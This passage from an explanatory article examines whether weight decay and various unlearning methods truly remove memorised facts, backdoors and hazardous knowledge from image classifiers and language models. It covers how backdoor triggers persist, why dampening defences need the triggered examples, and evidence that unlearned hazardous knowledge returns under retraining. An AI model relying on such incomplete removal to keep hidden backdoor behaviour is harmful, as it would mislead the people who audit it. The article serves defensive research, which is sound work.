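Weight decay looks even less promising while the tampered examples are still in the training data. The wrong sums in *To grok or not to grok* had random answers, so the network needed separate weights to memorise them. A backdoor is more like a rule, because one link from the trigger to the attacker's chosen answer fits every tampered example. Tampering with 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set would affect 5,000 images, and in the one-weight model from earlier, a pattern of strength 5,000 keeps 99.98% of its weight at λ = 1. Decay might even favour the backdoor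 over memorising the tampered images one by one, since a shared rule needs a smaller norm. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues cite an earlier defence that relied on the loss falling faster on tampered images than on clean ones early in training, which suggests that backdoors are easy to learn.

### Switching weight decay on late

To remove something after training, decay has to act on a network that has already learned it. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested how the timing of decay affects image classifiers in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, usually for 200 epochs. They switched decay off partway through some runs, switched it on partway through others, and applied it for only 50 epochs in the rest.

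Weight decay from the start of training gave an error of about 5% on unseen CIFAR-10 images. Starting decay at epoch 50 gave an error of about 7%, roughly the same as with no decay. Stopping decay after about 100 epochs did not hurt accuracy. When decay lasted only 50 epochs, the gain in accuracy over a network without decay depended heavily on when those epochs came.

| Epochs with decay | Gain in accuracy on unseen images |
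|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 1.92 percentage points |
| 25 to 75 | 1.39 percentage points |
| 50 to 100 | 0.24 percentage points |

Networks that had weight decay only from epoch 50 to 100 ended with a smaller weight norm than those that had it only at the beginning, but they did worse on unseen images. Bjorck and colleagues later reported a similar pattern. The pattern also appeared in networks without batch normalisation, so the effective learning rate in normalised layers can't fully explain it.

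In Golatkar and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs, λ was 0.0005, and the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step into later ones and here made both the updates and the decay about ten times as strong. By a rough calculation, decay from epoch 50 to epoch 200 would leave updates from the first 50 epochs with only about a quarter of their direct contribution. Yet the network performed no better on unseen images than one trained without any decay.

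The researchers measured accuracy and did not test whether weight decay removed any particular content. The training images stayed in the data throughout, so training kept reinforcing whatever the network had memorised about them. The results suggest that a developer can't get the benefits of early weight decay by adding it at the end of training.

### Choosing which weights to shrink

If the aim is to remove one telephone number, uniform decay is a blunt tool. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derived exactly what it does to the examples that should stay. They considered a simple linear classifier and an unlearning method that gives the forget set new random labels at every step. Their model has at least as many weights as examples and fits all its training data, so its score on a retained example is the same before unlearning as it would be after retraining without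 the forget set. If z is that score and Γ is the cumulative decay factor, unlearning changes the score by

(Γ − 1)z + (effect of the random-label updates)

With Γ = 0.9 and z = 4, decay lowers the score by 0.4. It lowers every retained example's score by the same 10%, regardless of how much the example overlaps with the forget set. The other term depends on that overlap and is zero if there is none. If decay acted alone, it would also shrink scores on the forget set by 10%, so the classifier would give the same answers as before.

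Removing chosen content therefore requires a way to choose which weights to change. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) compared many unlearning methods on image classifiers, including one that favours sparse weights and one that selects weights by their importance to the data to be forgotten.

**Sparsity-promoting fine-tuning.** This method, from Jia and colleagues (2023), continues training on the retain set with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If κ is the strength of the penalty, a plain gradient step becomes

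w_new = w − ηg − ηκ · sign(w)

where sign(w) is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The last term removes a fixed amount at each step instead of a fixed fraction. Suppose ηκ = 0.00001, and two weights of 0.01 and 1 receive no gradient. After 1,000 steps the small weight has reached zero, while the large one has lost 1%. Weight decay of 0.001% per step would take about 1% from both.

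This penalty removes a weight unless the average gradient from the retain set opposes the penalty with a magnitude of at least κ. The method therefore removes weights that are small or that have little effect on the retain-set loss. The penalty doesn't depend on the forget set, so a rare but useful fact is as vulnerable to removal as the plumber's number. It also acts only on individual weights, so it can't remove one fact and keep another that uses the same weights.

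**Selective synaptic dampening** (Foster et al., 2023) shrinks weights that are much more important to the forget set than to the retain set. A weight is important to a set if changing it slightly would greatly alter the model's predictions on examples in that set. The method estimates this importance using the Fisher information, which for a single weight is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's predictions.

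A weight with an importance of 4 on the plumber's page and 0.1 on everything else is a good candidate for dampening. If its importance elsewhere were 5, it would be a poor candidate, because shrinking it would damage other knowledge. In the example of the plumber and the baker, the retained links depend on all four weights that carry the plumber's number, so dampening would either leave the number in place or damage those links.

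The method also needs the forget set, or something close to it. This requirement is reasonable when a person asks a company to delete a known page, but it is a serious limitation for removing a backdoor, because the defender usually doesn't have the triggered examples.

**Learning a separate decay rate for each weight.** Ramesh and colleagues developed a method called FADE for data that arrive in a stream. In a linear model, it updates each weight by

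wᵢ ← (1 − λᵢ)wᵢ + η · error · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the input that the weight multiplies, and the error is the correct answer minus the prediction. Here λᵢ is itself the fraction removed per step, without the extra factor of η. FADE writes it as λᵢ = e^γᵢ and adjusts γᵢ after each example:

γᵢ ← γᵢ + θ · error · xᵢ · hᵢ

θ sets how fast the decay rates change, and hᵢ is a running estimate of how much a higher γᵢ would have raised or lowered the weight. For a positive weight, more decay would have made it smaller, so hᵢ is negative. If the input is positive and the prediction was too low, the weight should have been larger. The product of the three terms is then negative, so γᵢ falls and the weight decays more slowly from then on.

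Ramesh and colleagues tested this on a stream with 20 inputs. Only five affected the correct answer, and every 20 steps one of those five reversed its effect. The decay rates settled near 0.02 for the five useful inputs and 0.9 for the other 15, so the model averaged over about 50 steps for the useful inputs and forgot what it learned from the others almost immediately. The average squared error was 1.65 with FADE, 2.73 with the best fixed decay and 3.63 without decay.

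In a second task, the student network was trained to match a teacher network in which some outputs stayed the same while others changed slowly or quickly. FADE, applied only to the final layer, had about half the error of AdamW (0.0073 against 0.0138). Much of that gain seems to come from decaying only the final layer, because a well-chosen fixed rate there gave an error of 0.0099. FADE's advantage over a fixed rate was smaller in the earlier experiment with shuffled character labels, where its accuracy was 80.7% against 80.1%.

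FADE adjusts forgetting to improve the next prediction, regardless of whether anyone wants the content removed. If the plumber's page keeps appearing in the stream, his number helps prediction, so the update rule favors keeping it. The rule also doesn't speed up the removal of dormant content. If an input is always zero, as a backdoor's trigger would be in clean data, the adjustment to γᵢ is zero and the weight keeps decaying at its existing rate.

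### Weight decay added to language-model unlearning

Developers can also add ordinary weight decay to an unlearning method that chooses its targets in another way. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine methods on Zephyr-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The aim was to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security while keeping general knowledge.

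The methods fall into two families. RMU, Adaptive RMU and RSV push the model's activations on the unwanted text towards random values. NPO, DPO and SimNPO train the model to make unwanted answers less likely. The labels KL and MSE refer to two ways of protecting the model's other answers.

Dang and colleagues suspected that these methods make a model fragile. They tested this by replacing one wrong answer option in general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the unwanted text. The unmodified model scored 58.4% on the original questions and 59.8% on the altered ones, so the change didn't make the questions harder for that model. The researchers hoped regularisation would keep the treated models' accuracy equally stable. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and then with weight decay of λ = 0.01.

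| Method | Hazardous questions (lower is better) | General questions | General questions with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.2 → 28.9 | 56.8 → 57.1 | 47.3 → 49.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 → 29.1 | 56.7 → 56.6 | 43.3 → 39.2 |
| RSV | 28.4 → 27.6 | 56.6 → 56.3 | 48.8 → 49.5 |
| NPO + KL | 27.2 → 27.3 | 55.8 → 55.7 | 29.4 → 24.8 |
| NPO + MSE | 26.2 → 28.2 | 56.2 → 56.1 | 43.2 → 38.7 |
| DPO + KL | 27.1 → 26.5 | 53.7 → 53.7 | 40.8 → 36.1 |
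| DPO + MSE | 25.9 → 27.4 | 53.5 → 51.8 | 24.9 → 30.1 |
| SimNPO + KL | 26.8 → 28.5 | 55.9 → 56.0 | 33.3 → 45.4 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 27.1 → 28.9 | 55.9 → 56.8 | 31.2 → 48.5 |

Decay did not improve forgetting. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly with seven of the nine methods and fell slightly with the other two. Accuracy had little room to fall, since guessing among the four options would score 25%. On the altered questions, decay helped with five methods and hurt with four. Dang and colleagues conclude that decay often fails to make the models steadier.

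The changes on the altered questions range from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 17.3, which is surprisingly large because λ = 0.01 would barely shrink the weights at a typical fine-tuning learning rate. Each condition has only one figure, with no measure of how much repeated runs differ, so some of these changes may be variation between runs. The gains with both versions of SimNPO are large enough to make the experiment worth repeating.

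Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor. In their view, the unwanted terms become triggers that disrupt the model, while the knowledge behind them remains. Their relearning tests support the claim that the knowledge remains. When they retrained the unlearned models on text about computer security alone, the models also regained knowledge of biology, and vice versa. Their remedy adds random noise to the activations on ordinary text during unlearning. It made the models steadier with all nine methods, but the forgotten knowledge came back faster under retraining. They did not run the relearning test on the models with added decay, so their results don't show whether decay made the forgetting more durable.

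### Forgotten examples that come back

The strongest evidence on durability comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who used classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. In one experiment they tried to make a ResNet-18 forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. A model retrained without those pictures classified about half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy on them down to around 50%, so by this test they had succeeded.

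The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set alone, which contained none of the 500 pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. The retain set therefore doesn't contain enough information to classify those pictures, so the unlearned models must still have held the missing information in their weights. The effect appeared with many different unlearning methods. It didn't appear with typical pictures, but only because a model can classify those correctly without training on them.

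One method in the comparison was just to continue training on the retain set with weight decay of λ = 0.001. This comes closest to testing whether ordinary decay erases learned content, but the decay was probably very weak. The learning rate was at most 0.00001, and 100 epochs come to about 39,000 steps if the batch size was the same as in the original training. Over that many steps, decoupled decay would shrink the weights by less than 0.04%. An L2 penalty inside Adam could shrink weights with little gradient much more. Poor results from this baseline would therefore be weak evidence about what strong decay could do.

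Another baseline halved every weight at once and then fine-tuned the model on the retain set. Decoupled decay at the settings above would need about 69 million steps to halve the weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that predict whether unlearned content will return. Models resisted relearning better when their weights had moved further from the original weights, measured as the norm of the difference. Content returned more easily when the network still worked at every point on a straight line between the original and unlearned weights.

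Distance alone isn't enough to show removal. Halving the weights of a fully scale-invariant network moves it a long way from the original, but it still computes the same function, as does every network on the line between the two. The second measure would correctly show that they are connected despite the large distance. Anyone using distance as a sign of removal would have to discount the part that comes from shrinking.

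Based on this finding, Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods that push the weights away from their original values while keeping accuracy on the retain set. These resisted relearning better than the existing methods they tested. Weight decay also moves a model away from its original weights, but it pulls them towards zero rather than in a direction chosen to disturb the forgotten content.

Shrinking can also be combined with noise. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes repeatedly mixing the current weights with freshly drawn random ones. If each round multiplied the current weights by 0.9, less than 10% of each original value would remain after 22 rounds, and the random part can mask what is left. Repeated often enough, this mixing alone turns the network into something like an untrained one, so the full method has to balance mixing against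 keeping useful knowledge.

### Traces inside the network

A model can also give the same answers as a retrained one and still differ from it internally. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tried to remove a whole class of images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For reference, they retrained ten models without that class, because retrained models also differ somewhat from each other. They then compared activations in the last hidden layer with those of the retrained models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean greater similarity.

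| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes | Similarity to retrained models on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| After selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |

Selective dampening reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept most of the accuracy on the other classes. Internally, however, the dampened network was barely more similar to a retrained model than the original network was. A membership inference attack scored 4.9% on the dampened network and 26.3% on the retrained one. As in Kaleem's experiments, a score so far below the retrained model's suggests that the network's knowledge of the class was suppressed instead of removed, though the low score can look like better privacy.

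A mismatch in activations doesn't by itself prove that the content is still there, because a method can disturb a network without leaving anything recoverable. Yong and colleagues therefore also trained the models further on a small part of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until accuracy reached 90%. They report that mismatches were associated with faster recovery. They also say that activations within the range of the retrained models do not certify complete forgetting.

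Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, traced how ordinary training can bring back forgotten content in knowledge-graph embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each person, place or thing and use those lists to score possible facts. The plumber would have one list, and both his telephone number and his town would depend on it. To make the model forget the telephone number, an unlearning method changes that list, which also makes the model worse at giving his town. Later training on the town moves the list back, which also restores the telephone number.

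A retrained model can also regain some deleted facts, because facts in a graph help to predict one another. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave both models the same further training and subtracted one gain from the other:

leakage = (gain of the unlearned model) − (gain of the retrained model)

After unlearning with one recent method, the model ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the retrained model did. During further training, it regained about as much as the method had removed, on top of what the retrained model regained. Fazel and colleagues then built a method that predicts how later training will move the shared lists and chooses changes that this training is less likely to undo. Its leakage was 46% to 63% lower than that of the strongest existing method on one graph and 50% to 82% lower on another.

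Their experiments did not test weight decay, and these models are much simpler than language models. But the same repair would counteract decay wherever wanted and unwanted content share weights. If decay shrank the plumber's list, his telephone number and his town would both fade, and training on the next pages about his town would help restore both.
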